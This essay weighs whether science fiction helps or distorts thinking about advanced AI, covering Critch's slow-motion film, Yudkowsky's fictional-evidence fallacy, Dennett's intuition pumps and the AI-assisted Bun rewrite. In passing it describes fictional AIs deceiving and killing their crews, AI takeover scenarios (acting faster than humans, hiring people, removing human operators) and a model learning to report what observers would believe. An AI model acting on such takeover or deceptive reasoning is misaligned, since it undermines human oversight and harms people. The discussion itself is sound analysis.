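# Does science fiction help or hinder thinking about advanced AI?

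## The dispute and its terms

People who try to picture advanced AI, meaning computer systems that match or outdo humans at most intellectual work, usually draw on stories and on their everyday skill at reading people. Novels and films showed thinking machines to a mass audience decades before anyone built a machine that could hold a conversation. Reading people means working out what somebody wants and knows, and so what they will probably do next. Writers on AI disagree about whether either is much use. Some think that stories prepare people for possibilities that would otherwise sound absurd, and that a capable AI is enough like a person for the ordinary skill to work on it. Others think that stories leave people with made-up ideas about AI, and that a machine won't necessarily have a humanlike mind.

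Two short passages, written almost fifteen years apart, show the disagreement about stories. One is a comment on a post that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published on 14 June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Critch suggested explaining why AI might be dangerous by showing people a film in such slow motion that the figures barely move, because humans might look like that to a machine that thinks far faster than they do. The commenter liked the idea and added that reading science fiction improves people's judgement on this point. After so many monologues and descriptions of AIs making decisions in milliseconds, the commenter found it much easier to imagine the possibility as plausible.

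Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had argued nearly the opposite in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned a film or Isaac Asimov's robots. "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you", he wrote. He argued that a story is not evidence about the real future, however well the writer has thought it through.

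The commenter and Yudkowsky both describe a reader who hears about a future machine and immediately, without effort, thinks of a fictional one. The commenter thinks this helps the reader, while Yudkowsky thinks it does harm. Yudkowsky objects to what readers do with stories afterwards, not to science fiction itself. He has written a good deal of fiction, including a short story about minds that think faster than the ones they encounter.

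### The machines people have in mind

A few fictional machines come up often in this argument. HAL 9000 is the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). It is soft-spoken and seems faultless until it reports a breakdown that has not happened. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills all but one of the crew. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network named Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity, then sends a robot assassin in human form back in time. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world.

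The robots in Asimov's stories, which he began publishing in the 1940s, are mostly well-meaning. They follow Three Laws: a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. In many of the stories, these rules lead to behaviour that nobody expected. Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is an operating system with a woman's voice. Her owner falls in love with her, learns that she is talking with thousands of other people at the same time, and loses her when she and the other operating systems leave.

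The Terminator is blamed for by far the most trouble. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She says people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence and no human intent at all. Her claim about real systems is disputed, and not everyone who worries about the Terminator's influence would accept it.

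### Intuition pumps

Critch called his slow-motion film an "intuition pump", a phrase the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined in an argument about machines.

In 1980 another American philosopher, John Searle, published a thought experiment against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how Searle imagines himself alone in a room, where someone slips Chinese characters under the door. He follows a program for handling them, just as a computer would, and passes back suitable strings of characters in reply. People outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands no Chinese. He argues that a programmed computer might likewise appear to understand a language while understanding nothing.

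Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, a commentary on Searle's paper, called Searle's argument an intuition pump, "a device for provoking a family of intuitions" through variations on one basic thought experiment. An intuition pump is a short imagined case built to bring out an intuitive judgement. Someone who dislikes the conclusion of a formal argument can look for a false premise, but an intuition pump makes an answer feel obvious, and the listener may not know which detail of the case produced the feeling.

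Dennett did not mean the term "intuition pump" purely as an insult. He wrote in *Intuition Pumps* that the great and influential works in the history of philosophy have been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid", and his examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. He thought some pumps were good and some were bad. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on his method, describes how he tells them apart by "turning the knobs". He treats every detail of the imagined case as a knob on a control panel, then changes one at a time to see whether the intuition remains. If it survives a wide range of settings, it probably responds to something essential in the problem. If it vanishes when one detail changes, it depended on that detail, and the next question is whether the real problem shares it.

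The Chinese Room is an example of this, since philosophers have long varied its details, including the size of the program. The story gives the impression that the man could answer a note fairly quickly by leafing through a manual. Dennett objected that such pictures mislead the reader, as the New York Review of Books exchange and later summaries of his view show. According to the New Statesman (2024), imitating a human speaker would take billions of lines of code, and Dennett thought that people could not really conceive of a computer doing this. They imagine a man with a phrase book instead, and correctly conclude that he does not understand Chinese.

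One can also vary the Chinese Room by changing whose understanding is at issue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the "systems reply", which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system may understand even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the entire program, so that there was no system outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Dennett was not persuaded. In the New York Review of Books, he compared looking for a part that understands to looking for the part of a person that enjoys a pizza, when it is the whole person who enjoys it.

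This showed where the two men disagreed, which was not clear from the original story, though it did not force either of them to give in. It is hard to see how else one would find out where they disagreed.

The same test can be applied to films. If Skynet were software in a data centre, with no metal skeletons, the film would lose almost everything frightening about it. A serious argument that AI is dangerous would be unaffected, so the skeletons were never part of that argument. Now suppose the skeletons are back but Skynet isn't hostile, and merely pursues an assigned goal that humans happen to obstruct. Some people find that they are no longer worried, and their worry seems to have been about malice. Others are as worried as before, and have learnt that their fear of AI didn't depend on the plot.

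Critch's readers also varied the assumptions in his intuition pump, though not all of them used Dennett's vocabulary. Several lowered the speed ratio (how many times faster the machine thinks than a person) from ten million to one hundred. Others kept the thinking fast but asked what would happen if the machine still moved slowly in the physical world. They disagreed about how much of the worry remained after these changes.

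### Reading minds

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict from this what they will do. The word "theory" is a little misleading, since nobody has to reason it out. A woman stops at her front door, pats her pockets, frowns and walks back to her car. Anyone watching knows that she wants to get into the house, has just noticed that she doesn't have her key, and thinks it may be in the car. The watcher will also correctly predict that she will keep searching the car even if the key is lying on the path behind her, because people act on what they believe and she doesn't know the key is there.

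Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human, as when a driver says the car is being stubborn or an owner says the dog is jealous of the baby. Whether it is a mistake depends on the thing in question and on what one wants to predict about it, though people often use the word as an accusation. The car has no attitudes, but the dog may well have something that resembles jealousy in a few respects and differs from it in others, and an owner who assumes it is jealous may predict what it will do rather well.

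The opposite habit, mechanomorphism, is assuming that an AI must be rigid, logical or limited because it is a machine. The popular image of AI combines the two habits. Scientific American describes the Terminator as an antagonistic robot that runs only on ruthless logic, while Javorsky sees a scheming soul in the same figure. The character has a human enemy's motives but behaves mechanically. Someone could therefore correct one error and keep the other.

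The influence of stories is also tied to that of theory of mind. Audiences follow characters by guessing what they want, so a screenwriter has to give them a machine whose wants they can guess at. The scenes with HAL work because viewers start to suspect that it is hiding something and try to work out why. A machine that defeated every such guess would make a poor character, so a reader who learns about AI from fiction will mostly meet AIs that human theory of mind can handle. Fiction favors such AIs because they suit drama, and real systems may or may not be like them.

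### Three ways to improve an intuition

The commenter under Critch's post wrote that science fiction improves judgement. "Improves" could have meant at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as the same.

"Help" could mean making a possibility thinkable. Before people can weigh the chance that a machine will act too fast for anyone to intervene, the idea has to occur to them and seem possible. Javorsky makes this point when she says, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." A reader who responded to Max Harms's essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* reports that a novel helped them grasp the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, which led them to the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the future of AI.

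It could also mean giving the possibility the right probability. This requires calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they turn out to be right. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "70%" on a hundred occasions is right about seventy times. Making an idea thinkable usually raises the probability people give it, but whether that is an improvement depends on where they started. If the correct probability of some AI disaster were 10%, a film that raised one viewer's estimate from nearly zero to 5% would help, but the same film would do harm if it raised another viewer's estimate from 10% to 40%.

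In a similar exchange under Critch's post, one commenter granted that the slow-motion film might be persuasive but asked whether it pushed people towards an accurate view of the risk. Another answered that for people who see no risk, or don't understand it, the film does so more reliably than most brief arguments. That claim has little bearing on an audience that is already alarmed.

Finally, "improves" could mean predicting details correctly, such as what the machine would want, how it would behave, what would go wrong first and how people would respond. Stories consist almost entirely of details that novelists are free to make up. The commenter who praised science fiction pointed out that nearly everyone who watches the first two *Terminator* films fails to notice how often the robot misses its shots, even though it has several seconds to aim at the head. The films make a lethal machine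 easy to imagine but get its speed badly wrong, and the audience doesn't mind because the robot aims about as well as a person.

A case from outside AI separates the three more clearly. According to the discussion of Harms's essay, the film *Contagion* (2011), about a pandemic, led Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, to order 100 million doses of vaccine instead of 30 million. If the account is right, the film helped by making a worldwide scramble for vaccine thinkable to the person who had to plan for one. It gave him no way of knowing how likely a scramble was. Relying on its details would have led him to greatly overestimate the death rate, because the film's virus is much deadlier than Covid-19.

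A story can help a reader imagine a danger while distorting their sense of how likely it is or what it would look like. People who say fiction helps and people who say it misleads may therefore both be right about the same reader and the same book.

### What divides the parties

With the terms sorted out, two questions remain, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Psychologists can study how stories affect people's beliefs without settling anything about machines. They can show a film to some people and not to others, then test whether the viewers consider new possibilities, change their probability estimates, or carry over details from the plot. Yudkowsky's warning and the commenter's testimony are both predictions about the results of such studies, and each rests so far on what its author has noticed in conversation or in their own thinking.

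Evidence on how well human or fictional models fit existing AI systems has to come from the systems themselves. The test is whether someone who treats an AI as a sort of person, or as a sort of HAL, predicts its behaviour better than someone who does neither. The answer could differ between systems and could change as developers build new ones. It also determines how much the psychology matters. If films strongly influence belief, that is a problem if their machines are nothing like the real ones, but it might do some good if the resemblance is close in some respects.

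The questions overlap in one respect, because people's expectations of an AI may affect how it behaves. Scientific American reports research from the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot set off a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot behaved as they expected. If that finding holds up, a story can change the machine's behaviour as well as the viewer's beliefs, and a fictional picture of AI may become accurate partly because people expected it to be.

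## The case for fiction: stories make machine speed imaginable

Critch began using his slow-motion film after about twelve years of trying to persuade people, inside and outside universities, that AI could wipe out humanity. They usually asked him for a single story of how it would happen. When he gave them a plausible one, they found a way to avoid that disaster and went back to believing there was no risk. When he told them another, they did the same. Some of them eventually noticed how many such stories there were.

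These listeners' reaction was understandable. Suppose AI could destroy humanity in twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance. Someone who hears about them one at a time is right to think that each probably won't happen, but the chance that at least one will is 64%. The figures are invented, and real dangers would overlap, which would usually lower the total. Still, a good answer to one story doesn't rule out the others.

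By 2022 Critch had begun to talk about speed before telling any story. He would say that transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, then have the other person watch a film of people at a station as a train comes to a halt, which looks almost like a still photograph. After about half a minute, he would ask them to imagine the next year turning out fine for humanity while AI systems all over the world decided and acted ten million times faster than people. The year would last ten million years for the machines. Humans would seem "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" to them, and the machines could easily take them apart for fuel or carbon, since humans would be to AI as plants are to humans, and human civilisation shows little regard for plants.

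The film makes it easy to believe one part of that comparison, that people would seem very slow to a fast machine. But it gives no reason to think the machine would treat them as raw material. Gardeners are much faster than plants, yet they tend them. One commenter asked why a superintelligence would care about people's atoms, when it could get carbon more easily elsewhere and humans are the only thing that has ever built a superintelligence. A machine's speed makes its goals more important but doesn't show what they are.

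Plants are also less inert than Critch's comparison requires. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a blog post about AI that has to react to video and sound without delay, points out that slowing down a film of very fast movement reveals intelligence we miss at normal speed, and that speeding up a film of a growing plant does too. If a machine played a recording of people fast enough, they would no longer look like rocks to it.

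### Thirty conversations

Critch said he had tried this on about thirty people. He showed the film to roughly half of them and only talked to the rest. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans to plants, but those who watched the film seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

This is very weak evidence. Critch doesn't explain how he chose who saw the film, and he may have shown it to people who already seemed interested. He held the conversations and judged the reactions himself, knowing what he hoped to see. Everyone heard the comparison with plants, so we can't tell what an ordinary conversation would have done. The film also adds half a minute of silence, which might make people think harder whatever was on the screen. He could have tested that by showing some people a silent film of the same length on an unrelated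 subject, such as waves on a beach.

The larger problem is that Critch was looking for ideas about danger, and having more of them doesn't make anyone's estimate of the danger more accurate. Finding out whether the film improved those estimates would take a controlled experiment. Still, the result fits Critch's complaint about single stories, because listeners who invent their own disasters can't dismiss the danger by rebutting his story.

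### What happens between two human actions

The film shows what people might look like to a fast machine, but leaves out what the machine does in the meantime. A fiction writer can include this by pausing the scene after a character speaks and describing everything the machine thinks before the character speaks again. This can make a fraction of a second feel like a long time.

Early in *Her*, a man asks the AI he has just installed whether she has a name, and she immediately answers "Samantha." When he asks where she got it, she says she read a book of 180,000 baby names and picked the one she liked best. He is astonished that she read a whole book in the second after his question, and she tells him it actually took two hundredths of a second.

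Viewers mostly laugh at this, but by the end of the film the same fact has become sad. Samantha tells him that being with him is like reading a book she deeply loves, but reading it so slowly that "the spaces between the words are almost infinite". During what was a conversation for him, she waited through gaps so long that she built a life in them. She experiences something close to the frozen platform in Critch's film, but she loves the man standing on it, so the difference in speed doesn't have to bring the contempt found in the comparison with plants.

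The television series *Person of Interest* conveyed machine speed differently, by showing an AI's simulations at normal speed. Its central AI, called the Machine, watches New York through cameras and phones. In the episode "If-Then-Else", first broadcast in January 2015, the Machine's human allies are trapped in the New York Stock Exchange. While they stand waiting for instructions, the Machine simulates their attempts to escape. The audience watches an attempt until one of the allies dies, and then the episode jumps back to the moment before the attempt and shows another. A commenter who recommended the episode to Critch's readers remembered the Machine taking about ten seconds to pick the best of 800,000 possibilities.

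According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), more than ten million people watched *Person of Interest*, and its co-creator, Jonathan Nolan, sought out Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind while working on it. He credits them and his fellow writers for the technical details. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an interview from the week after "If-Then-Else", Nolan says the AI in the series is "not really anthropomorphized at all". That is true of its appearance, since it has no body, but it's harder to accept about its character, because Semafor describes the Machine becoming vulnerable, sympathetic and even heroic, until the hero gives his life to save it.

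The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem completed *Golem XIV* in 1981. The book has hardly any plot. The American military builds a supercomputer, Golem, to plan wars, but it loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. It tells them that evolution only ever served to pass on the genetic code, and that human beings are more or less a by-product. It also describes kinds of mind that they could not follow it into, and eventually it stops talking. Readers feel the distance between Golem's mind and their own without being told how fast it thinks, because they are in the audience, trying to keep up with a lecturer who has simplified everything for them.

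Good depictions of the speed difference seem to be rare. Someone on another forum asked for realistic ones and got only a few suggestions: Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", the *Bobiverse* novels, and recordings of speedrunners, who finish video games as fast as possible. The person who suggested the recordings said they had shown how skilled a player can become at a game. One of Critch's readers had used the strategy game *StarCraft* similarly, asking a friend who used to play it to imagine an opponent that commanded every unit perfectly at every moment. Neither the recordings nor the *StarCraft* example is fiction, though the perfect opponent is imaginary.

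### How fast is ten million times faster?

The speed ratio in Critch's argument is a processor's clock speed divided by a brain cell's firing rate. A 1-gigahertz processor goes through a billion cycles a second, and a brain cell can fire roughly a hundred times a second, so the ratio is ten million. If thought sped up by the same factor, one second would contain ten million seconds of thinking, or about 116 days.

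At the ratio of a hundred that some readers preferred, one second would stretch to 100. The film slows time by a smaller factor of 26. According to a commenter who looked up the details, the artist, Adam Magyar, shot it at 1,300 frames a second, and it plays at 50.

| Time that passes for people | Felt by the machine at 26 times | At 100 times | At 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millisecond | 0.026 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours |
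| A quarter of a second (a quick reaction) | 6.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 29 days |
| One second | 26 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 116 days |
| Eight hours of sleep | 8.7 days | 33 days | 9,100 years |
| One year | 26 years | 100 years | 10 million years |

The film runs for two minutes and covers about 4.6 seconds on the platform. If it were slowed ten million times, two minutes would cover 12 millionths of a second, in which someone walking briskly would move less than the width of a hair. The people in the film already look frozen, even though the slowdown is nearly 400,000 times smaller than the one Critch asked his listeners to imagine.

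This ought to help him, since one of Dennett's knobs, the difference in speed, has gone from ten million down to 26 without visibly weakening the comparison. But the choice of scene matters too, because people waiting for a train hardly move anyway. A reader suggested a similar film in which a girl runs along the platform, and another was surprised by how still everyone else stayed while she ran past. Some of the stillness therefore comes from the commuters rather than the camera. Players in a football match slowed 26 times would look slow, but they wouldn't look like plants.

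The same arithmetic applies to the stories. Samantha reads her book in a fiftieth of a second. A person reading four names a second would need twelve and a half hours, so she is about two million times faster. If a person needed an hour to think through each of the Machine's 800,000 possibilities, the whole set would take 91 years. To do that in ten seconds, one after another, the Machine would have to think nearly 300 million times faster than a person. But it could instead run thousands of simulations side by side, each at a much lower speed, and the episode would look the same.

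### Turning down the speed

Critch's commenters disputed both numbers behind the ratio of ten million. For the brain, one pointed out that a hundred firings a second is only a rough figure, and that the timing of firings matters down to a few millionths of a second when people locate a sound. Another said that the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second and the typical one about once. With those figures, the ratio could be a million or a billion. Choosing one over the other would not change anyone's estimate of how fast people think, which suggests that the ratio does not really measure thought.

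The gap between clock speed and thinking speed is easier to see in the machine. A large language model produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. It has to finish one token before starting the next, and each one requires an enormous amount of calculation. If a model on a 1-gigahertz chip writes a hundred tokens a second, which would not be unusual for a commercial system, each token takes ten million clock cycles, enough to use up Critch's entire ratio.

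Commenters made the related points that a whole brain running ten million times faster would have to get rid of its heat, and that image-recognition models, though much smaller than the AIs people worry about, still struggle to process sixty frames a second. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk, treats machine speed as one of six premises behind the fear of a runaway AI, and also questions whether intelligence resembles processor speed. If it doesn't, a faster mind may just get stuck on the same problems sooner.

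The usual reply is that the argument holds even with a much smaller ratio. Suppose that engineers are 100,000 times worse than the brain at getting many parts to work together. Hardware with a ten-million-fold advantage would still be a hundred times ahead. This is a calculation of what might be possible, not a prediction, but several people who thought ten million was silly found a hundred plausible and thought the argument mostly still worked at that ratio.

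A machine that thinks a hundred times faster can't necessarily act a hundred times faster in the physical world. Motors and limbs become hard to control above certain speeds. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its velocity, so a drone flying a hundred times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, and no existing drone could withstand that. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a message from London to New York takes at least 19 thousandths of a second. At Critch's ratio, that would seem like more than two days to the sender.

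Computer scientists describe this kind of limit with Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a job, and the machine thinks *r* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*r*). When a job is nine-tenths thinking, a machine that thinks 100 times faster finishes it about 9 times faster, and one that thinks ten million times faster finishes it 10 times faster. The remaining tenth, which might be moving things or waiting for a reply, limits the speedup. For a job that is 99.9% thinking, the same two machines give factors of 91 and 1,000. The disagreement over *r* therefore matters mostly for work that is almost all thinking, and for other work it would be more useful to argue about *f*.

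People are the other major source of delay. One commenter said that an AI trying to take over the world would need to deal with humans, who would respond at human speed. Others thought this was more worrying than reassuring. If waiting for people slows an AI down, then whoever lets it act without asking gains an advantage. A military drone that needs an operator's permission to fire will lose to one that doesn't, so its owners have a reason to remove the operator. Competition therefore pushes *f* in the formula towards one.

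A machine with time to spare between a person's sentences could consider each reply from several angles, check facts online, and never blunder from tiredness or distraction. It could also hold a thousand conversations at once, hire employees for jobs that need a body, and set up companies for them to work in. Critics answered that a worldwide revolt organised by telephone was still mostly hand-waving, and that the machine would first need a lot of unmonitored bandwidth. One person tried to settle how much a speed ratio of 100 was worth by imagining a war in which one side got only four days for every year the other side had. The slower side would probably lose, even if its meetings were perfectly secure.

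The film can't show a mind that differs from a human one in anything but speed. It shows only people, so viewers have to imagine the watcher, and they will probably imagine someone like themselves with more time. One of Critch's readers disliked this suggestion of a human who is merely faster. He preferred to explain that an AI trained to report on the world might learn to say what a human observer would believe instead of what it knows. Slowing down a camera can't reveal a difference of that kind. *Person of Interest* has the same weakness, since the Machine rehearses escapes much as a good commander would if he had a century. *Golem XIV* is much better here, because Lem's machine cares about different things than humans do.

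Critch's defenders could reply that the familiar comparison of people to gorillas or ants also depends on assumptions about what sort of mind an AI will have, and those could easily be wrong. Speed is likely to matter for almost any sort of mind. A commenter who had explained AI risk to policymakers said that they often respond to short arguments by saying engineers should simply make the machine think like a human. The film is a fair response, because a machine that thought exactly like a human but a hundred times faster would still do a hundred years of thinking in one year.

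### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

In May 2026 a programming project gave people a real case to compare with these stories. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it with a pre-release version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the story.

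The original program had 535,496 lines. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns of one language into the other, had the result written up as a guide, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. In each, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another made the corrections. At the busiest times, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, about 64 in total. One engineer supervised. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

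Doing three years of engineers' work in 11 days is about a hundred times faster than one engineer. That looks like the ratio Critch's more cautious readers had settled on four years earlier, but very little of it came from fast thinking. Spread across 64 copies, it makes each copy only 1.6 times as fast as an engineer, and the copies worked through the night while an engineer would not. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would have taken three engineers 6,000 hours. Sixty-four copies running for 11 days add up to nearly 17,000 hours, so each copy did about a third of an engineer's hour of work in every hour it ran. This is rough arithmetic on one man's estimate, and it understates each copy's speed because there weren't always 64 of them. Even so, the hundredfold speed came mainly from the number of copies and the hours they worked.

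The volume of text supports the same conclusion. Sumner reports 690 million tokens of output in total, or about 730 a second for the whole group and 11 a second for each of the 64 copies. People speak at three or four tokens a second. The copies were often waiting, so they must have written faster than their average when they were active, but nothing here resembles the speed at which Samantha went through the baby names. Her thousands of simultaneous conversations are much closer to what happened.

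The copies also spent a lot of time waiting. Two minutes into the first full run, they began undoing one another's work because they were all using the same tool to save files. Later, a single slow search command would freeze the disk for minutes at a time, and the machine ran out of space and crashed more than once. Anthropic (2026), in a guide based on this and similar projects, explains that Sumner kept the Rust compiler out of the writing stage because it took minutes to run. A colleague translating a different program ran his compiler constantly because it took seconds. This is a small example of both the commenters' bottleneck and their reply to it, since the engineer rearranged the work so that fast writers spent less time waiting for slow equipment.

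Many copies can make up for a lack of speed only if the work can be divided among them. Anthropic says that translating a program suits many agents because thousands of files can be translated separately, the old code shows what the new code should do, and tests can check whether it does. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that repeating the project would require an engineer who knows the program very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go. Sumner's bill would have been about $165,000 at public prices. If every step of a job depends on the one before, as in a long proof, the other 63 copies have little to do, and the pace depends on the speed of a single mind.

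Sumner's position was a little like that of the people on Critch's platform. In the busiest hour, the copies saved 695 sets of changes. At one stage there were about 16,000 compiler errors, and The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the copies worked on them from midnight to 11:30 a.m., partly while Sumner slept. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would have taken him 23 days to read at one line every two seconds without stopping. He read a lot of the code, but mostly he watched for patterns of error and changed the instructions that produced them.

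Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had long been unhappy with Bun's code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old version should be good enough for a million lines that no human had reviewed. He has a point, since Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced. Most of them came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one, a step inside a check ran in the version for developers but was missing from the version for users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19. Kelley also admits that he hadn't thought the technology was capable of such a rewrite.

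The new version was in use by July, when Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside it. The first stable release for everyone came out on 20 August, according to Bun (2026). Sumner had merged the translation on 14 May, when he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. The copies took 11 days to do the translation, and another 98 days passed before the stable release. Some of those 98 days went on new features, and some on security reviews and further testing.

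## The case against fiction: stories are not evidence

Anyone who doubts Sumner's account of the Bun translation can look at the code and the list of faults, so the translation is evidence about how fast AI systems work, even if people argue over what it shows. Nobody can check whether Samantha read her book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. Spike Jonze chose that number, so it is evidence about what he thought would get a laugh rather than about how fast AI systems work.

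Yudkowsky's complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* starts from this difference. LessWrong's short reference entry, *generalization from fictional evidence*, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. It defines the fallacy as drawing real-world conclusions from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction. Selection alone can mislead, as when a pollster interviews only people leaving a casino, and a novelist also makes up the answers.

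People who bring up *The Matrix* usually say it's only a starting point, and ask what is wrong with using the thinking a writer has already done. Most of Yudkowsky's essay answers them, and he doesn't accuse anyone of believing that films are true.

### A plot has to pick

A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can give one outcome 30%, another 20%, and so on, but a novelist can't. Yudkowsky demonstrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. There is also a significant chance that the hero is somebody else. A whole book written this way would be unreadable, so the author has to choose one outcome, even if the characters don't know what it is.

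Each detail a writer adds makes the story less likely to come true. Suppose a plot depends on five details: an army builds the first dangerous AI, the AI gets access to the internet, it hides what it wants, an engineer notices, and her superiors ignore her. If each has a 70% chance of happening and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The story is probably false even though each detail is more likely than not. With ten such details, the chance drops below 3%. If the details tend to occur together, the story is more likely than this, but it can never be more likely than its least likely detail.

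People often find a detailed statement more credible than a general one, even when the general one must be true if the detailed one is. This mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy, and Harms, who writes novels about AI, lists it first among his reasons why fiction changes minds. He suspects people make it because detail usually comes from someone with real experience, while people who are lying or ignorant stay vague. That is a reasonable way to judge a witness, but novelists are good at inventing detail.

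Harms has mistaken fiction for fact himself. At a party, he boldly told an important stranger that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel a few years earlier and remembered it as a surprising fact.

The 17% is the probability of only one plot, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about AI. Critch's listeners forgot this when they dismissed his disaster scenarios one at a time.

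Writers also choose plots for reasons that have little to do with probability. In a 2002 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation taking over. He thought this scenario might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robots, but that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

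In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson drew attention to a longer list of biases in science fiction, published in 1990 by John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer. Cramer pointed out that writers limit the power of a technology because too much would spoil the suspense. The future has to resemble the present, or readers get lost. Stories follow a small group of people, although thousands play key parts in most real revolutions. And a character can't be much more intelligent than the writer, which is a serious handicap in a book about superintelligence. Lem got around this by having Golem talk down to its audience.

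These biases push in different directions. The need for conflict probably makes fictional AIs more hostile than a fair sample of possible AIs would be, while the need for suspense makes them weaker and easier to beat. Someone who has just watched *The Terminator* might worry too much about malice and too little about losing to an AI. It would be hard to correct for both biases, and Yudkowsky thinks correction isn't enough, because the corrected story would still describe a single future with no probabilities.

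### Wars that never happened

When Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone of someone asking about a war on another planet or the fall of a medieval Italian city. He concludes that they don't treat the films as prophecy, since people who had seen them did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet attacks. But they still remember the film as a precedent. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of a case.

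People form categories in the same way. Someone who has seen three zebras expects the next one to be fast and good to eat. Viewers who have seen three Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek*, form a category too, and they picture cold people in black with heavy mechanical steps when someone mentions connecting brains to computers. Yudkowsky compares this to a racial stereotype based on no evidence at all. These viewers skip the obvious question of why a computer link would make anybody less kind.

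Yudkowsky has made this mistake himself. In a discussion of whether such links would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who is the most advanced traveller in the book but doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realized that Tunç didn't exist and that Vinge had simply chosen to write him that way.

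Yudkowsky allows that this decision might be evidence. If Vinge wrote Tunç that way because he expected brain links to achieve little, the novel is weak evidence, like any informed person's opinion, but it is no evidence if the plot just needed a weaker Tunç. A reader usually can't tell from the novel which reason applied, and would do better to ask the author.

A companion essay, *Making History Available*, describes the opposite mistake, which is treating real events like fiction. Most people read about history in print, as they read novels, and are no more moved by it than by a story. Yudkowsky suggests reading history, including the fall of Rome, as if one remembered it, so that the real past comes to mind as readily as the films do. One of his readers warned that people who vividly remember only the famous episodes, chosen to suit the usual account, will still have a biased sample, although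 it will consist of real events.

### The first 98 bits

Yudkowsky's essay says that people who begin by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, are jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering.

A bit of evidence, in this sense, is enough to double the odds of a hypothesis. In a game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one object from about a million. A 100-bit proposition is so specific that it starts as one of 2^100 equally likely possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Its prior odds are therefore about 2^−100, and 98 bits of evidence multiply them by 2^98:

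2^−100 × 2^98 = 2^−2 = 1/4

Odds of 1 to 4 are a 20% chance.

| Bits of evidence | Odds of the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.3 × 10^30 | practically zero |
| 50 | 1 to 1.1 × 10^15 | practically zero |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 107 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |

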